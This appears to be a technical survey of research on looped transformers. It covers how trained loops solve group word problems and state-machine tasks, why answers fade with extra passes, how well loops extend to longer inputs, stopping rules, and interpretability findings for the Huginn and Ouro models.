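*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the block fixed and varies the number of passes. Its main tasks resemble tracking a ball under swapped cups. The input is a sequence of rearrangements, and at every position the network has to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. There are 24 possible rearrangements of four cups and 120 of five. The 60 rearrangements of five cups that take an even number of swaps form a smaller task of their own. These sets of rearrangements are called groups, and the tasks are called group word problems.

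In almost every network that learned such a task, the solved part of the sequence grew from left to right by a steady number of positions per pass. For four cups and a two-layer block, the rate matched the number of passes allowed in training:

| Passes for a sequence of length $n$ | Positions per pass needed to finish | Positions per pass measured |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
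| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

Since the block is the same in every row, the number of passes must have set the rate. The networks learned to go just fast enough to finish by the last pass. With $2n$ passes they took two passes per position, although a block of the same size can be trained to handle four positions in one pass. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training avoids faster solutions, because they don't know whether those would have been equally easy to find. But on the parity task, no network went slower than about one position per pass, no matter how many passes it had.

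The doubling method for swapped cups would solve all 32 positions of a sequence in five rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks with only about eight passes for 32 positions, which is enough for this method but too few to handle one position at a time. The networks still worked from left to right, at about two positions per pass, and ran out of passes. Their average accuracy was 69% after eight passes, 95% after 12 and 97% after 16. They worked the same way even when given position labels, which the doubling method needs for addressing. The theorem that a looped transformer can solve such tasks in about $\log n$ passes therefore doesn't predict what these networks learned.

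To check that the moving boundary was more than a pattern in the outputs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one pass and let the loop continue. The replacement never damaged earlier positions, and it damaged later ones only if the network hadn't solved them yet. The line between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the measured rate.

Two common tests can miss such an algorithm. One test skips a pass and checks whether the answer changes, and the other measures how similar successive passes are. If the network finishes early, its state stops changing, so skipping a late pass doesn't change the answer and the late passes all look alike, whatever the earlier passes did. In 50 networks trained on simpler tasks, skipping a single pass never changed a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded the pass at which each position's answer settled.

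### When training finds the algorithm

Whether a network learned a task depended partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues trained 22 networks from scratch on the group of 60 rearrangements with $n$ passes, and only eight learned to combine long sequences. Training usually worked when it started from a network that had already learned the task with a different number of passes. All four networks moved from $n$ passes to the tighter schedule succeeded, and their rate rose from one position per pass to two.

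No network learned the full set of 120 rearrangements with the usual schedule of gradually longer sequences. The obstacle was the size of the table for combining two rearrangements, which has 14,400 entries, compared with 3,600 for the group of 60 and 576 for four cups. When training first spent a long time on sequences of two, all ten networks learned the task. The groups of 60 and 120 are both as hard as any problem in the complexity class NC1, so a task's complexity class didn't predict whether a network could learn it.

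Zhang and colleagues revealed one input per pass to force the network to process the inputs in order. This worked for parity but failed for the group of 60, which networks could learn when given the whole input from the start.

The evidence that weight tying favors this algorithm is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with an effective depth of 12 whose layers shared their weights to different degrees. When the networks had the same total number of weights, those with three or more separate sets of weights failed to learn the group of 60. But when the networks had the same width, so that less sharing meant more weights, the fully tied network had the lowest accuracy.

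### Running a state machine given in the input

In the cup tasks, the rule for combining rearrangements never changes, so a network can store it in its weights. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the rules in the input instead. Each input contains a starting state, a list of actions, and a table that gives a small state machine's next state and output for every combination of state and action. The network has to report the state and output after each action.

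Leaving out the outputs, a table for a machine with four states might look like this:

| Current state | Next state after action 0 | Next state after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | B |
| D | A | C |

Starting in A, the actions 0, 1, 0 lead to B, A and B.

The network is a simple interpreter, since the same weights run whatever machine the table describes. The machines have four, six or eight states and two or four actions. Their symbols have random names, and the table's rows are in random order. Eight states, four actions and two outputs allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ tables, and training used about 34 million examples, so the network can't have memorised them all. A few of the smallest machines may have appeared in both training and testing.

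The network loops a two-layer block. On every pass, the block receives the original input again, but no signal for the position or pass number. In the basic version, Zhou and colleagues ran the block once per action and trained the network only on the state and output after the last action.

The trained networks solved position $k$ at pass $k$, which the training schedule partly explains. Training includes lists of every length up to 32, and a list of $k$ actions gets $k$ passes, so the network must solve position $k$ by pass $k$. The same holds in longer lists because the causal mask prevents later actions from affecting earlier positions. The schedule doesn't stop the network from finishing sooner, though. When Zhou and colleagues allowed two passes per action, the network solved position $k$ at pass $2k-1$, slowing down much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

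### Swapping one vector

To test whether later steps depend on this state, Zhou and colleagues ran the same machine on two lists of actions that differed only in the first eight. They copied a single vector, the one at position 8 after pass 8, from one run (the source) to the other. A shorter example with the table above shows the expected result, with the swap at position 2:

```
                           position:   1  2  3  4  5
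actions in the receiving run:          0  1  0  0  1
states in the receiving run:           B  A  B  C  B
actions in the source run:             0  0  0  0  1
states in the source run:              B  C  D  A  A
receiving run after the swap:          B  C  D  A  A
```

If the vector holds the current state, replacing A with C should change every later state to match the source run.

Zhou and colleagues tested 256 pairs of lists, and the swap should change the result for 237 of them. In each of ten networks, all 237 runs matched the source exactly in state and output for the remaining 24 steps. The correct answers appeared one pass at a time, as in an ordinary run.

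This is much stronger evidence than the patching test on the cycle. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 8 can't contain information about later actions, so the network must have computed those 24 steps after the swap, starting from the copied vector. But both runs used the same table, so the test doesn't show that the vector contains only the state.

### Answers that fade

A network can compute an answer correctly and then lose it. Researchers call this overthinking when extra passes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues measured it by running their networks for up to 64 passes or more on lists of 32 actions. These are the average results for the last position under different kinds of training:

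| What training checks | Correct at pass 32 | Correct at pass 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The last position | 100% | 22% |
| Every position | 100% | 94% |
| One randomly chosen position | 100% | 99.8% |
| The last position, after a varying number of passes | 100% | 98% |

The network in the top row loses its answers quickly, with accuracy down to 61% at pass 33. Its training checks position $k$ only at pass $k$, so nothing rewards keeping the answer after that. If training instead checks a random position at the end, the answer at position 5 may have to last until pass 32. A network trained this way learns to keep its answers, even though training still checks only one position per example.

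Varying the number of passes during training also helps when average computation stays the same. Networks trained with exactly four extra passes got 30% of their answers right at pass 64, while those trained with a random number between zero and eight got 86% right. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, found that randomising the number of passes makes answers steadier from one pass to the next but doesn't guarantee a better algorithm, since it can also steady a poor one.

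Overthinking also appears on other tasks. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped transformers to combine made-up facts, as in finding the spouse of a song's performer. The facts were in the training data but not in the input, so the networks had to store them in their weights. In every network, the right answer's score relative to its closest rival rose to a peak and then fell as the passes continued. Varying the number of passes in training slowed the decline, but supplying the input again at each pass didn't solve the problem. Overthinking also affects some looped language models, such as the Ouro models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which were trained with four passes and run for six.

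Another remedy changes how one pass hands its result to the next. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied a small looped network called TRM on hard Sudokus. TRM replaces its whole state at every update. After 36 further updates, it had lost 19.7% of the puzzles it had already solved. Their own version, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards each new result:

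$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, $z_t$ is the block's new output, and $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on learned scores. A value near 0 keeps the old state almost unchanged. On the same puzzles, InfiLoop lost none of its solutions.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a loop can safely run forever only if it reaches a suitable fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. The fixed point has to depend on the input, and nearby states have to move towards it. The SUBLEQ machine has both properties by design, through its halt instruction and its rounding stage. A trained loop has to learn them, and training on a single fixed number of passes does not reward either one.

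### Freezing a finished position

It seems safe to stop updating a position once its answer is correct and will stay correct. Some looped models stop updating positions to save computation. The Universal Transformer, for example, can copy a position's state forward instead of updating it. Zhou and colleagues tested the earliest possible stopping point by freezing each position's vector at the pass where its answer first appears.

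Freezing the vectors broke the computation, even in the networks that were best at keeping answers. In those trained on one random position, accuracy at the end of the list fell from 100% to 4%. Freezing two passes later restored it to 99.8%, and freezing four passes later restored it to 100%. In the networks trained with a varying number of passes, accuracy fell to 6% and returned to 99.8% only with the four-pass delay. Saving the answers outside the network while letting the vectors keep changing did almost no harm, so the answers were already right at the moment of freezing.

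The errors began at position 3. When the network computes this position at pass 3, the only difference from a normal run is that position 1 has missed one update. In the networks trained only on the last position, this lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%. Later positions therefore depend on how a state changes after its answer is readable. Zhou and colleagues don't know what those changes do. The network receives no position or pass numbers, so the changing state may help it determine the order of events when it computes later positions.

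The same effect appeared in a different kind of looped network, which other researchers had trained to solve mazes without overthinking. Without freezing, it solved all 32 test mazes. When Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel as soon as its answer settled, it solved none. When they waited two more passes before freezing, it solved 28, and when they waited four, it solved all 32. This is only one trained network, but the result makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to state machines.

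### Feature by feature with the compiled machine

The trained networks share some features with the SUBLEQ machine of Giannou and colleagues, but none has all of them:

| Feature | SUBLEQ machine | Cycle | Rearrangements | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored state | Exact values, kept until overwritten | Current node in most runs | Running result at each position | Current state at each position |
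| Addressing | Matches binary addresses | Has to find links by node | Has to find the neighbouring result | Has to find a row by state and action |
| Steps per pass | Always one | About one, or several if passes are few | From 0.5 to 4, set by training | One, or about half if training allows twice the passes |
| Program separate from weights | Yes | No, the input holds only the links and the question | Partly, since the input lists operations but the weights define them | Yes, the transition table |

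Stored state differs most in how long a value remains usable. In the SUBLEQ machine, a 5 in memory has the same bits after one pass or a thousand. Zhou and colleagues found that a value in their networks can become unusable to the next position within a few passes. In networks trained on every position, which keep their answers well, they copied the vector at position 16 from one run into another. When they did this at pass 16, the next position followed the source run in 95% of cases. At pass 20 it never did, even though the network's output layer could still read the right state from the vector. Part of the reason was that the next position had already computed its answer. Resetting that position to its earlier state made the pass-16 vector work again, but not the pass-20 vector.

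Zhang and colleagues found two kinds of storage in the four networks they tested. When they replaced the state of a solved position, the position stayed wrong in three of the networks, as an overwritten memory cell would, while the fourth recomputed the right value within a pass. The compiled machine can't recover a value once another valid one has replaced it.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, directly tested whether attention works like an address in networks that also follow links round a cycle. One run is at node C, whose link leads to D. A second run is at node A, whose link leads to B, but its input also contains a link from C to E. They copied only the attention pattern, which determines which columns the network reads, from the first run into the second, and left the contents of the second run's columns unchanged. If attention works like an address,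 the second run should look up C in its own input and output E, which neither run would otherwise do. It did so in 78% of cases. When they copied the result of the lookup instead, the second run output D in 81% of cases. Attention in the SUBLEQ machine likewise separates selecting what to read from copying it.

The same experiments show that one set of weights can do different things on different passes, since a single network could advance some walks by one node per pass and others by two. Wu and colleagues then trained small linear maps that adjust the state before an extra pass, leaving the block unchanged. With one map, the next pass advanced by one node in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced by two in 98.2%. The state can therefore determine which operation the block performs, somewhat as an instruction does. But accuracy fell to 56% by the third consecutive pass with the one-node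 map, whereas Loom has run compiled programs for 1,000 instructions. The maps also work better for steps that the network has already learned. After training that rewarded advancing one node per pass, the one-node map always worked, but the two-node map worked only 13% of the time.

None of these tasks requires the network to overwrite a memory cell at an address it has computed, so the experiments can't show whether training on answers would produce anything like the SUBLEQ machine's write stage. The state machine comes closest to a stored program, since its current state determines which rows of the table can apply next, much as a program counter selects an instruction. But it has at most eight states, or three bits of memory, compared with 19 bits in the eight-column SUBLEQ example.

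## Solving longer problems with more loops

The SUBLEQ machine handles a longer calculation by making more passes with the same weights. Similarly, a trained network that has learned a repeatable step from short problems should solve longer ones when it gets more passes. A network that has memorised short inputs, or learned a method that only works for a fixed number of passes, should fail on longer ones.

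In most of the tasks researchers use for this test, a problem with more steps also has a longer input. A network can therefore fail either because it can't repeat its step often enough or because the longer input disturbs each step.

### From mazes to looped transformers

The first networks to pass this kind of test were looped image-processing networks. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained them on easy problems, including small mazes and running sums, and gave them extra passes on harder ones, where they did better than networks without loops. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on 9 × 9 mazes that then solved mazes of 201 × 201. Earlier networks had broken down after many passes, so this one received the original problem again at every pass, a design called recall.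 The team also began training from a randomly chosen pass, to discourage the network from relying on the pass number.

*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023), which Papailiopoulos co-wrote, applied similar ideas to transformers that fit a function to examples in their input. Extra passes through the loop should bring the answer closer to the right one, so this task tests whether the answer converges, not whether the loop can handle longer problems.

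In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) studied longer inputs on tasks such as parity and binary addition. Their method, "step supervision", provides the number of steps but not the correct intermediate results. Training ran the block as many times as the problem required and checked only the final answer. Knowing the number of steps still helps a lot, since the number of passes can determine how much of a sequence a network solves per pass, as it did in the experiments with rearranged cups. Kohli and colleagues object that real problems rarely come with a known number of steps, and they instead chose the number of passes without regard to the problem's difficulty.

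### How far trained loops extend

Four papers from 2026 measure this more closely. Two are new to this report. *Beyond the Training Horizon*, by Liang, Jin and Pan, studies chains of relations between entities, and *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, studies graphs. The other two are Kohli and colleagues' experiments with made-up facts and Asher Labovich's *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*.

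| Study | Task | Longest in training | Longest solved | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | Combine facts | 12 facts | 19 facts | The right answer loses its lead as passes continue |
| Liang and colleagues | Follow relations | 11 relations | 19 relations, in 70% of cases | Stored states degrade and errors persist |
| Labovich | Running parity | 32 bits | 512 bits, the longest tested | Without recall, the final state depends too weakly on the input |
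| Yang and colleagues | Find connected nodes | Paths of 13 nodes | Paths of 4,096 nodes, the longest tested | Extra passes create false connections |

In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, no network solved chains longer than those it had trained on unless it ran more passes than in training. The extra passes helped only networks that had trained with more than four. With training chains of up to 12 facts, networks trained with six passes reached 14 facts and those trained with eight reached 19. Untied transformers with up to 24 layers did not get beyond their training length.

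Training also suggests that these networks found a reusable step. One needed more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of four facts, but then reached 19 facts with very few more updates. Finding the step seems to be the hard part, and it depends on luck and on the starting weights. The main experiments began with weights that made each pass leave its input unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, the results of five runs of the same design varied between no extension to longer problems and clear gains from extra passes.

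Labovich's running-parity result is the clearest sign that a network learned a repeatable step. At each position, the network must determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Attention was limited to a window of five positions, so information from the first bit needs more than 100 passes to reach the last bit of a 512-bit string. Training used at most 30 passes, but the best networks with recall still reached the accuracy ceiling on 512-bit strings after 500 passes.

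Without recall, every network scored zero on the longer strings. Labovich proves that a loop without recall almost always has only isolated resting states, so the input can only select one of them. The available states also change with the size of the input, so a selection learned on 32 bits is unlikely to work on 512. The SUBLEQ machine has no recall either, but its rounding stage gives it a separate resting state for each possible result. The method can therefore be built without recall, though it is hard to learn that way.

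### A longer input can disturb every step

Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of network to start at one entity and follow a list of relations to another. The first follows Fan and colleagues' design, with recall and one pass per input token. The second follows Kohli and colleagues' design, with no recall and a random number of passes, from two to eight, in training.

| Relations to follow | Passes matched to length | Random passes in training |
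|---|---|---|
| 11 (longest in training) | 100% | 97% |
| 19 | 70% | 41% |
| 29 | 2% | 3% |

The second column shows best-case results, because the researchers picked the best number of passes for each length after seeing the test results. With 30 passes, accuracy on 19 relations was only 23%.

Both networks solve longer problems than those they were trained on, but they use different methods. The first keeps the current entity in a single column at the end of the input, similar to the SUBLEQ machine's scratchpad, and its attention moves one relation along the list per pass. The second moves the entity itself along the list, so each column ends up holding the result up to that point.

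The first network's accuracy falls faster than it would with a constant error rate per step. If 70% of 19-step runs succeed, each step is right about 98% of the time, and about 58% of 29-step runs should succeed. Only 2% do, so each step must become less reliable as the input grows.

To find out why, Liang and colleagues compared inputs of 19 relations with inputs that contained the same 19 followed by ten more. Because of the causal mask, the shared columns are identical in both runs. Only the answer column, which comes last, can read the extra relations. In the longer runs, the network got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the answer column's state before a step with the state from the shorter run, the network got 83.6% right, almost the same as in the shorter run (84.0%).

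So the network could still carry out these steps, but the ten extra relations had corrupted the state it needed. In another set of inputs with 29 relations, the first error came at about the eighth step on average, although training had covered 11 steps. The length of the input was therefore causing errors before the network went beyond the number of steps it was trained on. Softmax may contribute, since every added column takes some of the attention.

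The network also has to keep its place in the list. Liang and colleagues found a signal in the relation columns that separates a relation due next from one already used. When they gave the 14th relation the state of a used one, the network skipped it, and accuracy at that step fell from 94% to 9%. Adding one fixed vector to the column restored accuracy to 94%. They had calculated this vector from relations 5 to 11, so the same signal works beyond the training length. But the signal weakens further along the list, with the measured gap between the two states falling from 28 units at relation 11 to 9 at relation 23.

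The second network has a related problem. An entity it computed five passes earlier is still readable, but the next step can barely use it, like the older states in the state-machine experiments. Here too, adding a fixed vector made the old state usable again.

Neither network reliably repairs a mistake. Of 64 runs of the first network with 19 relations, 21 went wrong before the last steps. Two of these later returned to a correct entity, but both then went wrong again.

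### A small compromise that grows

Yang and colleagues studied a simpler loop and could calculate exactly what it learns in training. It has one attention layer, with no softmax or feed-forward step. The input is a matrix $P$ whose rows spread each node's weight over itself and its neighbours. Multiplying $P$ by itself spreads the weight further, but never to a node with no connecting path. Each pass cubes the matrix, so after $t$ passes the weight has spread over $3^t$ steps. The network then counts two nodes as connected if the entry for that pair is large enough relative to the two nodes' diagonal entries.

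Under the paper's assumptions about the training data and starting weights, the state after $t$ passes is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right)$$

$E$ is a matrix that treats every pair of nodes as equally connected, and training determines $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the $E$ terms cancel and only the graph remains. But if the weight hasn't finished spreading when the error is measured, mixing in a little of $E$ lowers the average error, so training produces a $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

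This does little harm at the training depth but much more harm with additional passes. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.9 after three passes, it is about 0.72, 0.38 and 0.05 after four, five and six. As the factor shrinks, the graph becomes harder to distinguish from $E$, and unconnected nodes begin to look connected.

The result is a limited range of useful passes. A network that trained on four-node paths with three passes solved 16-node paths after six passes, but failed with fewer or more. Training with more passes leaves less of the spreading unfinished, which brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range. For networks that trained on 13-node paths, the effect was dramatic:

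| Passes in training | Longest path solved |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 nodes |
| 4 | 56 nodes |
| 5 | 1,000 nodes |
| 6 | 4,096 nodes (the longest tested) |

Yang and colleagues chose the number of test passes by looking at the test results, so their results are best cases. Training with more passes can also stall learning. From one set of starting weights, networks with up to four passes trained successfully, while those with six or eight barely improved.

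### Knowing when to stop

If too many passes can ruin an answer, a network needs a rule for stopping. Compiled programs contain their own halting step, but most trained loops do not. Their developers fix the number of passes, stop the loop when the output settles or the network's confidence is high, or train an extra component, called a gate, to end the loop.

A network's output can stop changing before it is correct. Kohli and colleagues found that a stopping rule based only on small changes in the output often stopped too early, while the network was still uncertain. The rule worked better when it also required a confident prediction. The answer can also be wrong when the network's whole state converges. One of Labovich's Sudoku networks reached a fixed point on four of five sample puzzles but solved none of the hard test puzzles, while another reached one on only two of five and solved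 37% of the hard ones.

After each pass, a gate estimates the probability that the network should stop there. Suppose it gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 after the first three passes. The chance of stopping at the first pass is 0.2, at the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at the third 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the rule is to stop once the sum of these chances reaches 0.5, the network stops after the second pass, when the sum is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

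In training, these probabilities also determine how much the error at each pass counts. If a gate rarely stops at the first pass, training therefore does little to improve the answer there. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated the weighting of errors from the decision to stop. They trained some networks with a gate and others with fixed weights for the error at each pass, then gave the second group a simple stopping rule based on the gap between the top two answers' scores.

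The task was arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and the model could make at most six passes. In the best setting, the simple rule reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.4 passes and 99% after about 1.6. A small gate needed 2.8 passes to reach 95% and a larger gate needed 3.6, and neither gate reached 98%.

Training the gate and the network together caused the damage, leaving the network with worse answers at the early passes. The gates were capable enough. When Popescu and colleagues froze a network that had trained with fixed weights and fitted a new gate to it, the gate worked well, but fitting a new gate to a network that had trained with a gate brought no improvement.

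The difference is smaller in the Ouro language models, which have their own gate. In 12 comparisons across two models, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer passes in seven, including three where it did both. Many of the differences were tiny, so the gate is a reasonable choice for these models but not clearly better than a simple rule.

These experiments mostly test whether a network can use fewer passes within the range it trained on, and provide less evidence about stopping on problems longer than any in training. The number of passes before stopping also doesn't equal the number of steps in a calculation, since the arithmetic networks often needed only one pass to finish expressions with several operations.

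### What extrapolation says about the algorithm

A network can solve problems much longer than those it trained on without following every step. In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts also did well on chains of 80. But patching the states in a 60-fact example showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. Several entities could lead to the same next entity, so after enough steps the starting point hardly mattered. The researchers removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that each relation always led from different entities to different entities. The results up to 19 facts come from this harder version.

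The same thing can happen in arithmetic. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the last two inputs are both 10, then

$$10(10s + 1) + 1 = 100s + 11 \equiv 11 \pmod{50}$$

The answer is 11 whatever $s$ was, so the network can ignore everything before those two inputs. With a prime number in place of 50, no nonzero input erases information in this way. The networks with matched passes also worked on longer inputs for all five composite numbers tested, but for only one of the three primes. With 50, the correct intermediate values were hard to read until near the end, though the final answers were right, while with the prime 11 they were readable at most steps.

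Success on longer problems is therefore stronger evidence of step-by-step computation when every step affects the answer. Even then, it doesn't show which method a network uses, since Liang and colleagues' two networks follow the same relations in different ways.

Failure is just as easy to misread. The transplanted states showed that the network that got 5.5% of its later steps right could still follow a relation. Yang and colleagues' loop spreads information correctly but fails because a small bias grows with every pass. A position encoding can also cause failure. Labovich first tried RoPE, a common encoding that represents positions as rotations, on the running-parity task, but it prevented the networks from handling longer strings. After he replaced it with the five-position window, networks with recall solved strings 16 times as long as those in training.

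## What has been found inside looped language models

When a model is trained on ordinary text rather than an artificial task, nobody knows what its intermediate results should be, or whether it has any. Most studies of the internals of looped language models have examined Huginn and Ouro, whose developers released the weights.

### Huginn and Ouro

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on about 800 billion tokens. Two layers called the prelude process the text first, then a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers called the coda turn the result into a prediction. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the prelude's output again on every pass. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32. With 32 passes, a token goes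 through 132 layers.

A language model built with a loop may not learn to use it. In Geiping and colleagues' first attempt, the state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore what the previous pass had computed, so it predicted text equally well with one pass or 32. The third attempt, with different normalisation and a much lower learning rate, produced Huginn.

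Ouro loops the entire stack of layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of the model, both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The researchers started with eight passes through the stack but cut the number to four when training became unstable.

| | Huginn | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the loop | 4 | 24 | 48 |
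| Layers outside the loop | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes in training | About 32, varying | 8, then 4 | 8, then 4 |
| Input supplied again at each pass | Yes | No | No |
| Training scores the prediction after | The last pass | Every pass | Every pass |

*ARLoop* (2026) describes a newer, fully open looped model with 1.2 billion parameters, 24 layers and three passes. The model was trained on 500 billion tokens.

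### What extra passes gain

Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro with one to eight passes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and science. The "Thinking" model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Passes | Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 52% | 19% |
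| 2 | 60% | 68% | 69% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 76% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| 6 | 66% | 74% | 69% |
| 8 | 64% | 72% | 39% |

The second pass brings most of the improvement, and the fourth adds very little. Beyond four passes, accuracy falls slowly on multiple-choice questions and quickly on long written solutions, perhaps because one wrong token can make the rest of the solution wrong.

Huginn gains more from its loop. When it writes out its steps, it solves none of the school word problems in the GSM8K test with one pass and 35% with 32. But it may not need all 32 passes. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a further-trained version lost no significant accuracy on four benchmarks with 16 passes, or on two of them with eight. Geiping and colleagues' results table shows Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, rising from 49% at 16 passes to 65% at 32. That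 rise is doubtful, because they also write that eight passes are nearly enough for this test, and the table may mix two scoring rules.

Comparisons with ordinary models need care. Ouro-1.4B scores higher than Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters, on GSM8K (79% against 73%) but lower on MMLU (67% against 73%). But the two models were trained on different data, and looping reduces the number of weights without reducing computation. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) puts Ouro-2.6B's computation per token at 2.63 times that of Qwen3-4B.

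*Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model, whose 24-layer block runs three times, with two ordinary models trained on the same data. The looped model beat a 24-layer model, which has the same number of weights, by 5.5 points on a word-prediction test after 839 billion tokens. It did worse than a 72-layer model, which uses the same computation per token. Looping therefore provided some but not all of the benefit of extra layers.

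That benefit doesn't seem to extend to storing more facts. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, and each model stored about two bits per parameter with or without a loop. Looping helped when a model had to combine what it had learned. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a three-layer block with four passes got 92% of the answers right. The same block with one pass got 11%, and an untied 12-layer network, which uses as much computation as the four passes, got 35%. All the networks had the same training budget, so the untied one might have caught up with more training. A six-layer block with two passes also got only 35%, so looping alone doesn't explain the result.

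### Three accounts of what a pass does

An extra pass could improve an answer in several ways, and each would leave different evidence inside the model.

| Account | What happens | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Every pass improves a rough version of the same answer | Early passes already give a similar answer, and the state settles |
| A deeper stack | Passes do different jobs, as separate layers do | The block's behavior depends on which pass it is |
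| A learned program | Every pass carries out a step that the next one builds on | Intermediate results appear in order, and replacing one changes the later ones to match |

The staircase and vector-swap experiments found evidence of the third kind in small networks. A model could also combine the three, for instance by refining most predictions and taking separate steps only for arithmetic.

### Looking for intermediate results

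*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests Huginn on arithmetic that it has to do without writing any steps. If the model calculates 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, it should arrive at 6 and then 7. Lu and colleagues looked for these numbers with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate state to show which words the state favors. They also used a version that runs the state through Huginn's coda first.

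Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both digits rose quickly in the rankings during the first few passes, and on average the final answer ranked higher throughout. In a step-by-step calculation, the intermediate result should have come first. They also mention that the two digits swapped places around the sixth pass in most examples, but they don't explain this, and it is hard to reconcile with the averages.

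The two lenses gave very different results. After the last layer of the block, the plain logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda version produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the plain lens produced digits and the coda version mostly didn't. A lens can therefore miss information that is in the state, and Lu and colleagues don't rule out a hidden chain of steps.

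Huginn is also a weak model to test, since it got only 19% of the full set of arithmetic problems right. On GSM8K without written steps, its accuracy was 3.1% with four passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256, compared with 25% when it could write out its steps. Huginn's extra passes don't replace chain of thought on this benchmark, although looped transformers can provably simulate it.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that allows for the layers between a state and the point where the model uses it. They measured how a small change in the state $h_v$ at one layer affects the state $h_t$ at a later layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

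$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates what it contributes to the later layer, and the output layer then converts the estimate into words.

For a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens shows words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first pass. In the second pass it shows "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and "Italy" remains in the later passes. For an easier question about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, "Paris" appears by the end of the first pass. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears from the second pass, but the right answer doesn't settle until the fourth.

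The boot prompt fits a short chain of steps, while the sum looks more like refinement. These are single examples, though, and Ouro's most likely next token is usually settled before the last pass. After three passes, it matches the final one 92% of the time.

When Huginn is asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appears in its states by the second or third pass. Tokyo is the final answer, so its early appearance is little evidence of intermediate steps. On a version of the boot question that asks about the currency before 2002, Huginn wrongly answers "the Euro", and "Italy" hardly appears in its states.

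### States that settle into a cycle

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracks the states of four looped models for up to 128 passes. The states soon stopped changing between passes in Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

A settled loop can still change its state within a pass. Suppose a block has two layers, where the first adds 4 to a number and the second halves the result. Starting from 4, the first layer gives 8 and the second gives 4 again. The state keeps alternating between 4 and 8, but each layer always produces the same value. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. They prove that the attention patterns must settle too, because the same weights act on nearly the same states.

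Some token states in Huginn keep changing from pass to pass. Geiping and colleagues plotted the states and found that some tokens, such as the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, circle through a series of values. Others drift steadily in one direction, which the researchers suggest could be a way to count passes. A pass counter would be useful to a program, but they didn't test whether the model uses it. Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens settle.

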